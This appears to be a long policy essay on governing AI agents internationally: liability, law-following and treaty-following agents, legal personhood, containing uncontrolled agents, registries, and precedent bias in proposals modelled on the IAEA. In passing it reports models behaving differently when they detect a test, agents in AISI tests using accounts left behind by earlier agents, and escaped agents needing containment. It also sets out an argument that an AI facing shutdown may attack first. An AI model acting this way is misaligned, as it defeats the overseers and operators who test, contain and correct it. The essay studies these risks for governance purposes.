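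Nobody could examine millions of agents the way governments can examine every rocket before it flies. The rule would be more practical if it covered only agents with access to important services, such as ports, hospitals, banks and power grids.

### Agents as tools

Several scholars see no need to change the legal status of AI agents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents "are fundamentally software", even when people call them digital workers. It uses the law on human agents, such as brokers and employees, to identify which harms to prevent, but does not apply that law directly to machines. On this view, the shipping company is responsible for its agent much as it would be for a badly programmed crane.

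International trade law takes a similar approach. In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law on automated contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law covers only contracts, so it would not help B, which had no contract with the shipping company.

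The tool view gets harder to apply as software becomes less predictable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses *Quoine v B2C2*, a leading case on an algorithm's conduct. In 2017 a trading program on a Singapore exchange sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, which Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 was a breach of contract. To decide what the seller had known, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind, because the program always did the same thing in the same circumstances. The programmer of a modern agent, by contrast, may have no idea what the agent will do in a foreign customs system.

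In July 2026, a British panel of lawyers and judges found a similar limit in English private law. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that the panel thought this law could generally deal with unintended AI harm, but left open who is liable when an agent works through many steps on its own and how to divide responsibility when several AI systems in a supply chain contribute to the damage.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that responsibility could extend to the agents themselves where tracing it becomes impractical. B could then blame the agent but would still have no remedy, because an agent has no money and no reason to fear a judgment. Strict liability for whoever deployed the agent would help more, and that party should have a right to recover from suppliers that contributed to the damage.

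### Agents that refuse to break the law

A second group of scholars wants to prevent violations rather than assign responsibility for them afterwards. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that companies design agents to obey the law even when a user wants them to break it. The agents would have legal duties but none of a person's rights. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds an analogue in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an estate that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax.

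Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to treaties. Maas also co-wrote LawAI's 2023 review of institutional models. Their agents would carry out a government's instructions except where doing so would violate a designated treaty. An agent could work through these steps before it acts:

1. It looks for treaty problems in its goal and its plan.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings.
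3. If the text is unclear, it consults other international law, or rulings by an arbitral body that the treaty names.
4. It estimates how likely a breach is and compares this with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. It goes ahead, or refuses and looks for another way to reach the goal.

An agent that worked this way at A's customs ministry should recognise that changing B's data would breach a promise not to interfere with public services. The scheme would not cover the shipping company's agent, because Maas and Olasunkanmi deal only with agents that states deploy. A treaty could require A to impose the same design on its companies through national law.

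The wording of treaties would also have to change. Many require governments to take "appropriate measures", which a ministry can do by drafting a law or appointing a regulator. An AI agent about to edit a foreign database cannot apply that phrase, so rules for agents would need to prohibit particular acts.

Governments would mainly gain credibility. When an agent breaks a treaty in its government's interest but without orders, other countries can't easily distinguish this from a deliberate violation. Maas and Olasunkanmi call such agents "henchmen" and give reasons to expect governments to misuse them. Unlike officials, agents are unlikely to leak evidence of a violation to the press, and they have no careers or foreign bank accounts to lose. If country B had good reason to believe that country A's agents could not attack its ports on purpose, it would have less reason to treat damage to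 them as deliberate.

AI systems can already produce competent legal argument. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the Jessup competition, in which students argue an imaginary case before the ICJ. The submissions received average to superior scores, some nearly perfect, although judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. Models have improved since then.

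An agent also may not reason as it appears to. *Treaty-Following AI* describes experiments by Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis on customary international law, the rules that arise from what states do and accept as binding. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they learned that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by non-profit groups, and had not looked for evidence of what states did. An agent may also favour the reading its own government would like, so A's and B's agents could interpret the same clause in opposite ways.

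*Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the framework fits badly with the underlying models because they are probabilistic. The number of decisions makes this serious. If a government's agents judged treaty questions correctly 99.9% of the time and faced a million a year, they would still get 1,000 wrong. Human officials make mistakes too, as Maas and Olasunkanmi point out. But thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day, which officials in different offices usually don't do.

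B would also have to check that A was using treaty-following agents and had not given the forbidden work to another department with ordinary ones. The two governments could test each other's agents until both were satisfied, but some models behave differently when they detect a test. Governments still have good reason to build such agents for their own protection, since an agent's violation can expose them to sanctions. But a distrustful rival could verify a promise to use them only with the same unfinished technology that limits on training depend on.

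### Could an agent be a legal person?

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that some advanced AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. They worry about conflict between people and capable systems with different goals. If people can switch off or retrain such a system whenever they like, it has little to lose by attacking first, and people who expect this have a reason to strike before it does. Enforceable rights would let both sides gain from long-term trade, making peace more valuable.

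Suppose an attack would gain an AI system 20 units once and end all trade, while peaceful trade would earn it 3 units a year. Peace is the better choice if the system expects to keep trading for at least seven years. But if the system eventually does everything better and more cheaply than people can, it may gain very little from trading with them, so the incentive for peace could fade when the system is most powerful.

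In *Of, for, and by the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that legislators could do so, but warned that people would use the systems as shields against liability and that courts would have no good way to hold the systems to account. That year, the European Parliament suggested considering "electronic persons" as a status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the European Commission did not take up the idea.

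The sides overlap more than this suggests, since Salib and Diamantis both co-wrote *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a 32-author report on agents that obey the law.

Legal personality under national law would not make an AI agent a person in international law. The main authority on how an entity other than a state can become an international person is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion *Reparation for Injuries*. In 1948, assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN itself could claim compensation from the responsible government, although the UN Charter did not expressly call the organization an international person.

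The ICJ reasoned that the UN's members had given it tasks, such as sending agents on dangerous missions, that it could not perform properly without rights of its own. The court concluded that the UN was therefore an international person and could bring a claim, even against a non-member country. It stressed that this did not make the UN a state, and that legal persons need not all have the same rights. Israel, which joined the UN a month after the opinion, paid it $54,628 in 1950.

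Under this reasoning, intelligence alone would not give an AI agent any standing. States would have to give it a function that required rights or duties, and it would receive only those the function required. For example, they might allow an AI system that monitors compliance with a treaty to report violations in its own name. But an ordinary agency with human staff could probably perform any such function using the same system.

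The later history of international organisations supports Bryson and her co-authors. The International Tin Council, which 23 governments and the European Community formed to stabilise the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985, owing banks and metal traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the members did not have to pay, because the Council was a separate legal person. The creditors recovered some of their money only through a political settlement. If the shipping company could make its agent a separate person with an empty bank account, B would be in the same position as the creditors.

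A law could require every AI system that acts on its own to hold capital or insurance. The system would then look much like a company, which is already a legal person and has human directors whom a court can question.

Legal personality also requires a way to tell one agent from another, a problem that *How to Count AIs* discusses as "individuation". An operator can run a thousand copies of a model at once, with different instructions and memories, and then delete them all. If one copy signs a contract and another breaks it, a court has to decide whether they were the same party. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject personality for treaty-following agents as superfluous and potentially counterproductive. That seems right for attribution. Salib and Goldstein address a different problem, and their proposal may deserve more attention if systems appear that nobody can simply switch off.

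### Agents that nobody controls

If an agent is already beyond its operator's control, B's first concern is to stop it. *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the research organisation RAND's definition of loss of control, which covers cases where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Such an agent is a hazard, and arguing about its legal status will not contain it.

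Maritime law has a rule for such hazards. In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground outside British territorial waters and leaked oil that drifted towards Cornwall. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil. Two years later, governments agreed on a convention that lets a coastal state act on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution. The state must normally consult the ship's home state first, keep its measures proportionate and pay for any damage beyond what was reasonably necessary.

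The rule would need changes for AI because the high seas belong to no country, while a server is almost always inside one. B can block traffic on its own networks, but it may not normally break into a data centre in A, where A's government has the power to order a shutdown. The Commission's articles allow a plea of necessity, but only when an act is the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously harm the other state's essential interests. Shutting down one server might meet this test, but disabling a data centre that also serves A's hospitals almost certainly would not.

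A treaty could settle this in advance. State A might promise to isolate an agent within, say, two hours of a warning from state B, and to let B's engineers help. The containment at Hugging Face reportedly used a Chinese model that its developer had already published, which suggests that technical help can cross borders even when relations are poor.

Companies and governments might try to use the hazard label as an excuse by claiming that an agent had escaped when they had set it loose or failed to guard it. The treaty should therefore allow others to contain an agent that has been declared uncontrolled, but still hold whoever deployed it responsible for the consequences.

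### Identifying and registering agents

All of these approaches work better if B can find out quickly whose agent it is dealing with. The false tip in Philadelphia dates from 18 July, and Anthropic published its report on 9 October, almost 12 weeks later. B could not keep its ports closed that long while it looked for the agent's operator.

LawAI's review describes one related idea, a proposal by Mulgan and others for a Global AI Observatory that would keep "a registry of crucial AI systems" as one of its six activities. The observatory would mainly supply facts for policymakers, so its registry might not help a customs officer identify an agent that had just logged in. The proposal in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, would be more useful to the officer. It calls for identifiers for individual running copies of a system, linked to information that others can consult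 before dealing with those copies.

*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that organisations should admit only registered agents. At B's customs service, such a rule could work as follows:

1. The shipping company registers its agent in A. The entry names the company, the underlying model, the permitted tasks and someone who can stop the agent at any hour.
2. The registry issues a digital key, and the agent signs each request with it.
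3. B's customs system checks the signature and admits the agent only for the listed tasks.
4. Both sides keep logs. If the agent misbehaves, B cancels its access and calls the contact.

Registration would not prove who had given the agent its instructions, so a dispute about direction or control could still take a long time to settle. Someone could steal keys, and Maas and Olasunkanmi list faked identities and certificates among the ways to deceive an agent. Accounts also do not reliably show who is acting. In the tests at AISI, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

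An unregistered agent could pose as a human visitor. A customs service can ask all its business users for a key, but a public health website has to let ordinary people in without one. Registration is therefore best suited to closed systems where an error could do serious damage.

International registration of AI systems could work as it does for aircraft and ships. Under the aviation convention, each aircraft has the nationality of the one country where its owner has registered it, and it carries marks that show this. Shipping has a similar system, with the well-known weakness that owners can choose a "flag of convenience". Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the largest fleets, although few of the owners live there. A country could attract AI companies in the same way, by asking few questions and ignoring complaints.

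B could refuse agents from registries that did not meet an agreed standard, much as Trager and colleagues propose restricting trade with uncertified jurisdictions. The standard should require the registering state to have the legal power to make an operator stop, and to investigate when another country complains. That would give B a government to deal with even when the agent belonged to a private company.

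## Do the omissions come from the precedent institutions?

The omissions come only partly from the precedent institutions. The most-cited precedents exempt many military activities and have no rules for AI agents, and the typologies cover both subjects only thinly. But the precedents, or treaties closely connected with them, do have rules on accident warnings, confidentiality, compensation and disputes, and the typologies include few of these.

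Precedent bias is the tendency of a typology to include only what its precedent institutions do, or only what they are best known for doing. The first version is easier to test. If it is true, the precedents should also lack whatever the typologies leave out.

### The test

The table checks the eight matters against four precedents. Writers on AI often cite two of them, the IAEA and ICAO. LawAI's review calls the other two, the WHO's emergency mechanism and the chemical weapons inspectorate, underexplored. Verification is the only one of the eight that both academic typologies of 2023 name as a task, though LawAI's typology also names crisis communication.

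| Matter | IAEA | ICAO | WHO | Chemical weapons treaty | Fits the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency halts | Can cut off its own aid | No power to ground aircraft | Advice only | Council can ask a member to correct a breach | Yes |
| Crisis communication | Passes on accident warnings | Crash notices to the states concerned | Outbreak reports within a day of assessment | Urgent help after an attack | Half: LawAI names it, Ho and colleagues do not |
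| Verification | Inspections | Audits of governments | Can ask a government to confirm a report | Inspections | Yes |
| Secrets | Confidentiality rule in its Statute | Protection for cockpit recordings | Limits on passing on governments' reports | Confidentiality annex | No |
| Militaries | Non-explosive military uses can leave safeguards | Exempt | No general exemption | Covered | Half |
| Compensation | Separate liability conventions | Separate conventions on airlines' liability | Covid-19 vaccine injury scheme | No scheme | No |
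| Disputes | ICJ or arbitrators | Council, then the ICJ | ICJ | Executive Council; ICJ if both sides agree | No |
| AI agents | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The hypothesis that the omissions come from the precedent institutions is right about three matters, wrong about three and half right about two. One of the three it gets right, the omission of AI agents, is weak evidence for it. Governments founded all four institutions long before AI agents existed, but an author who ignored precedents could have overlooked agents just as easily.

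The score also depends on what counts as a precedent. If the table included only the IAEA and ICAO, the omission of militaries would clearly support the hypothesis. The omission of compensation would also support it if only an institution's own permanent powers counted, because the nuclear and airline compensation rules are in separate treaties. The omissions of confidentiality and disputes count against it either way, since the IAEA's own Statute deals with both.

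Excluding the separate treaties would be hard to justify, because scholars of AI borrow from them when they write about control. Belfield's chip agreement is modelled on the NPT, and LawAI lists the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a common example. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that export controls are tools of states and groups like that one, not of the IAEA. The liability conventions are at least as close to the IAEA as export controls are, since the agency is the depositary of the worldwide conventions.

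### What institutions are best known for

The second claim has better support. LawAI divides its examples into common and underexplored, which gives a rough measure of fame that was not designed for this test. Under enforcement, the most prominent example is the IAEA, "in particular, its Department of Safeguards". Under emergency response, LawAI lists both the WHO's alerts and the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents as underexplored. Enforcement, which has the famous precedent, also has far more proposals, with 16 against two for emergency response.

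The choice of precedents could be a cause of the omissions or a result of them, since somebody with no interest in emergencies has no reason to cite the WHO. For the IAEA at least, the timing gives some support to the idea that it was chosen because it was already well known. Röhrlich recalls in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman cited the agency's creation as a precedent to the US Senate in May 2023, before either typology appeared.

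Schemes that cite less familiar precedents also tend to include less familiar functions. Gutierrez's plan draws on the WTO and includes an arbitration board. The UN advisory body also mentioned the WTO, and its list includes dispute resolution. Both may have wanted the function before they found the example, but these cases at least show that precedents can add to a scheme.

Ho and colleagues derived their functions from problems before grouping them into models, which should have protected them from precedent bias. Each of the eight functions appears in at least one model, so the grouping left none out.

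The paper's four objectives better explain why it omits compensation. They are to spread beneficial technology, harmonise regulation, ensure safe development and use, and manage geopolitical risk. None of them concerns what happens to people after harm has occurred. Ho and colleagues may have had familiar institutions in mind when they chose the objectives, but nothing in the paper suggests that they left out compensation because of a precedent.

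### Other explanations

Maas and Villalobos left out courts and arbitration because a literature review can classify only what people have proposed. This explains the gap on disputes well, but it is less convincing for compensation, because they also added 24 examples of their own choosing. Their list of bodies they did not cover even includes the European Nuclear Energy Tribunal, which can hear disputes about the Paris Convention on nuclear liability, a treaty that governs compensation for nuclear accidents.

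The main alternative explanation for the omission of militaries is that authors chose topics on which governments might agree. Trager and colleagues, for example, restricted their proposal to civilian AI. The drafters of the aviation convention faced a similar problem in 1944, because a treaty covering air forces would have been much harder to conclude. The AI proposals may therefore resemble the precedents because both avoid the same political obstacle, and the evidence isn't enough to tell whether this or copying explains the omission.

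Academic specialisation probably matters most for the omission of compensation. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz puts both incident reporting and nuclear liability under domestic regulation. Ortega's work on incident reporting draws on nuclear power and aviation, the same industries whose international agencies, the IAEA and ICAO, serve as models. So researchers did borrow these functions from these industries, but for national regulators, and a search limited to proposals for international agencies would have missed them.

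The date of the typologies reasonably explains their limited coverage of agents, which did far less in 2023 than in 2026. It does not explain the gaps on compensation and disputes, because the UN advisory body named both in December 2023.

No single explanation covers all eight omissions. The precedent institutions may well be part of the reason the typologies neglect militaries and emergency halts. The typologies probably omit disputes because few people had proposed courts for AI, and compensation because the people studying it were writing about national law.

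### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Much of the debate about precedents has been about whether nuclear technology is a suitable comparison. According to a 2023 article published by the foreign-policy think tank CIRSD, several people from the AI field, including Altman, Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury, wanted something like the IAEA, while several nuclear experts advised against it.

Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that governments act together only once they agree on what the danger is. Everyone understood how nuclear weapons could destroy cities, but a credible path from AI to a comparable disaster had not been established. According to LawAI, Stewart also doubted that inspectors could safeguard AI systems as they do nuclear material. Stewart preferred another IAEA service, which sends experts to assess how well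 a country's regulators have prepared for a nuclear programme.

In *Panic about overhyped AI risk*, Kaushik and Korda objected that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is too broad. Nuclear weapons are one class of technology, belong only to states and have no use except destruction or the threat of it. AI includes medical diagnosis and social media algorithms, and private citizens use it every day. In a passage that LawAI quotes, they wrote that regulating all AI indiscriminately would be like regulating "the concept of nuclear fission itself".

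*Can a dual mandate be a model* (Law and Ho, 2023) focuses on what AI governance could learn from an agency that both promotes and controls a technology. Hatz lists Law and Ho among those who consider software harder to monitor than nuclear material and who advise against copying any single institution. Lewis Ho is also first author on the typology that uses the IAEA as a precedent for two of its four models. This is consistent with that advice, since a model can borrow parts of an agency without copying all of it.

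Others rejected the nuclear model more completely. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argued that the technologies are too different. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that the comparison raises false expectations and distracts from rules for particular sectors.

Belfield answers three common criticisms:

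- Governments do not agree about the risk. Belfield replies that the leading ones already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing each new model will produce evidence about the rest.
- AI is intangible. A finished model is, but training one is not. On the trends Belfield cites, the largest run of 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as an H100.
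- The IAEA has failed. Belfield says most assessments find it remarkably successful at agreeing on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring compliance.

The first reply has gained some support since then. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents, which they would hardly have done without some shared concern. But Stewart thought a common definition of the danger was necessary, and a shared concern is less than that.

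The second reply is a strong argument about training but a weak one about everything that happens afterwards. Hatz notes that even Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on chips, accept that the release of a trained model's weights has no direct nuclear parallel. The reply also answers Kaushik and Korda only if an agency regulates a few very large training runs and leaves the rest of AI alone, as Belfield intends.

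On the third point, the two sides draw opposite lessons from the history of the IAEA. The agency opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took a leading role in non-proliferation with the NPT of 1968, and gained wider inspection powers in 1997. Belfield finds this encouraging because a modest agency grew into a respected one. Sepasspour and Law, whose objections LawAI reports, see it as a warning because an AI agency that needed 40 years to acquire its main powers would probably acquire them too late.

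Almost all of this argument is about inspections and the control of materials, though Stewart's suggestion about visiting experts is an exception. The critics cited here do not ask whether the nuclear liability conventions or the accident-warning treaty would suit AI better than safeguards do, and Belfield does not raise the question in reply. The quarrel over the analogy may have helped keep attention on the agency's best-known work.

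### What else the nuclear comparison is for

Hatz's review offers the best evidence that precedents can broaden thinking as well as narrow it. Hatz searched two academic databases, the preprint server arXiv and the web for English-language work that used the nuclear domain to draw lessons for AI, then followed up the reference lists. The 43 selected works fall into four problem areas:

- the early development and control of a transformative technology
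- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- domestic safety regulation

Only the third overlaps directly with the typologies. Across all four, Hatz finds that authors use the comparison both as a template and as a source of concepts, such as deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, turned mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals refrain from a bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure.

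A failed precedent can also be useful as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues explain that Moscow saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and they expect AI rivals to react similarly to any plan that locks in one country's lead.

Finally, Hatz finds that nuclear history makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revived the 1940s idea of international control and applied it to AI. Governments never put that idea into practice, so its revival counts against the view that precedents confine authors to what exists today.

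The sample favours the analogy, though. Hatz excluded works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations. Some short, dismissive critiques would fail those tests. Hatz does cite critics. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), for example, stresses that AI is a general-purpose technology and that private actors play a large part in it. But a survey of people who chose to draw lessons from nuclear history will tend to find that it offers lessons. The examples of wider imagination also mostly concern stronger control, so they would not have led anyone to a compensation fund.

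### What happens when negotiators copy treaties

Governments copy earlier agreements far more literally than scholars do. In 2008 Canada and Peru signed a trade agreement whose annexes listed goods and public bodies in Colombia. Canada was also negotiating with Colombia, and someone had apparently pasted in the wrong text. Allee and Elsig's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (2015) used software to compare several hundred trade agreements and found that most took the great majority of their wording from earlier ones. According to the abstract of a later version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), at least a hundred agreements took 80% or more of their contents from a single treaty.

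Researchers disagree about why governments copy text from other trade agreements. Allee and Elsig write in their later abstract that copying is most common among governments with few resources and among powerful ones that want to spread their own rules. In *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal studied labour and environmental clauses in a sample of 348 agreements from 1989 to 2009. They compared five-word sequences and mapped which agreements shared text. They found that efficiency explained the copying best and that power had no systematic effect. Both studies may be right, because labour and environmental clauses are often vague and governments have less reason to fight over them than over tariffs.

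Peacock and colleagues, including Snidal, who also co-wrote the typology by Ho and colleagues, warn that copying text can perpetuate familiar but inadequate solutions. They distinguish copying exact wording from using a template, which only indicates what kinds of provision to include, and from using a model, which can be looser still. The AI typologies borrow in this loosest way, so the trade research has little direct bearing on them.

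If governments started drafting an AI agreement, their lawyers might copy the chemical weapons treaty, and would then get its confidentiality annex and its article on disputes without having to think of either. Scholars lose those provisions when they reduce the treaty to the word "inspections", so in this respect the typologies include too little of the precedent.

Copying a precedent's text word for word also carries over rules that suit AI badly, such as the military clause that Nindler took from the IAEA's Statute. Belfield starts from the same passage but replaces the clause with a duty to ensure that frontier AI is not developed or deployed in an unsafe or insecure way. That wording could apply to an army's models as well as a company's.

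### The case for a short list

A typology has to leave things out, because one that covered every clause an AI treaty might need would be almost as long as the treaty. It can reasonably omit confidentiality rules and dispute clauses, since nearly any agency with binding rules would need them and they do little to distinguish one type from another.

This defence works less well for compensation and emergency response, which can be an institution's main purpose. The international oil spill funds exist to pay claims. A reader who uses a typology as a list of possible institutions will not find such a fund on it.

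Combining the models would not solve this. LawAI's review suggests hybrids, such as a regulator that also monitors compliance, but its four examples all draw on the seven existing models, so they lack any function that all seven lack. A note of about a page could fix most of the problem by listing the parts that every binding agency needs and the types of institution that were considered but left out. LawAI's review already does half of this by listing 13 kinds of institution that it doesn't cover.

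### Other ways to build a typology

Microsoft started from existing institutions, as is usual, when it invited experts on ICAO, CERN, the IAEA, the IPCC, the Financial Action Task Force and the Financial Stability Board to a day-long workshop on lessons for AI. This approach is quick and uses real experience, but the choice of these six institutions determines much of what the participants can learn.

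Researchers can instead start from single mechanisms. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes. Krawec asked how hard each would be to build for AI, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. A public database of news, research papers and company announcements scored highest, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers came next. A compulsory inventory of data-centre hardware scored low, because it would need an authority able to demand it.

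The last result usefully corrects estimates that a chip registry could be ready within a year. The technology may be ready by then, but the authority would take longer. Still, all 24 tools come from one department of one agency, so this method could not have uncovered the liability conventions.

A simple check would be to go through a precedent's founding text and record whether each article was kept, changed or dropped, and why. The IAEA's Statute has 23 articles, and the chemical weapons treaty has 24, plus three annexes. An afternoon's reading would have turned up confidentiality and dispute settlement, but not functions that governments put in separate treaties or dangers that the precedent never faced.

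Finding those requires starting from a failure. Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model from a data centre in country A, and a week later agents running on servers in country C use it to empty bank accounts in country B. The analyst writes down what each government would need as events unfold:

1. In the first hours, A has to decide whom to warn and how much to reveal about its model.
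2. On the day of the attack, B needs someone with the power to shut down servers in C.
3. Over the next week, C says it has deleted every copy. B wants proof, and one of the suspected copies is on a military network.
4. In the following year, B's banks want their money back, and C denies that it is responsible for what the agents did.

The analyst looks for precedents only now, one step at a time. The nuclear accident convention might help with the first step, the chemical weapons treaty with the third and the oil funds with the fourth. None of the four precedents in the table would help much with the second, so somebody would have to design a new power or rely on C's government.

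This example touches all eight matters because it was easy to write one that would. The method's main weakness is that authors can choose disasters that call for the institutions they already favour. One safeguard would be to use real incidents, of which there were several in 2026, and to have people who did not choose the incidents work out the functions. A typology built only from failures would also probably leave out joint research and the sharing of benefits, which the typologies of 2023 cover well.
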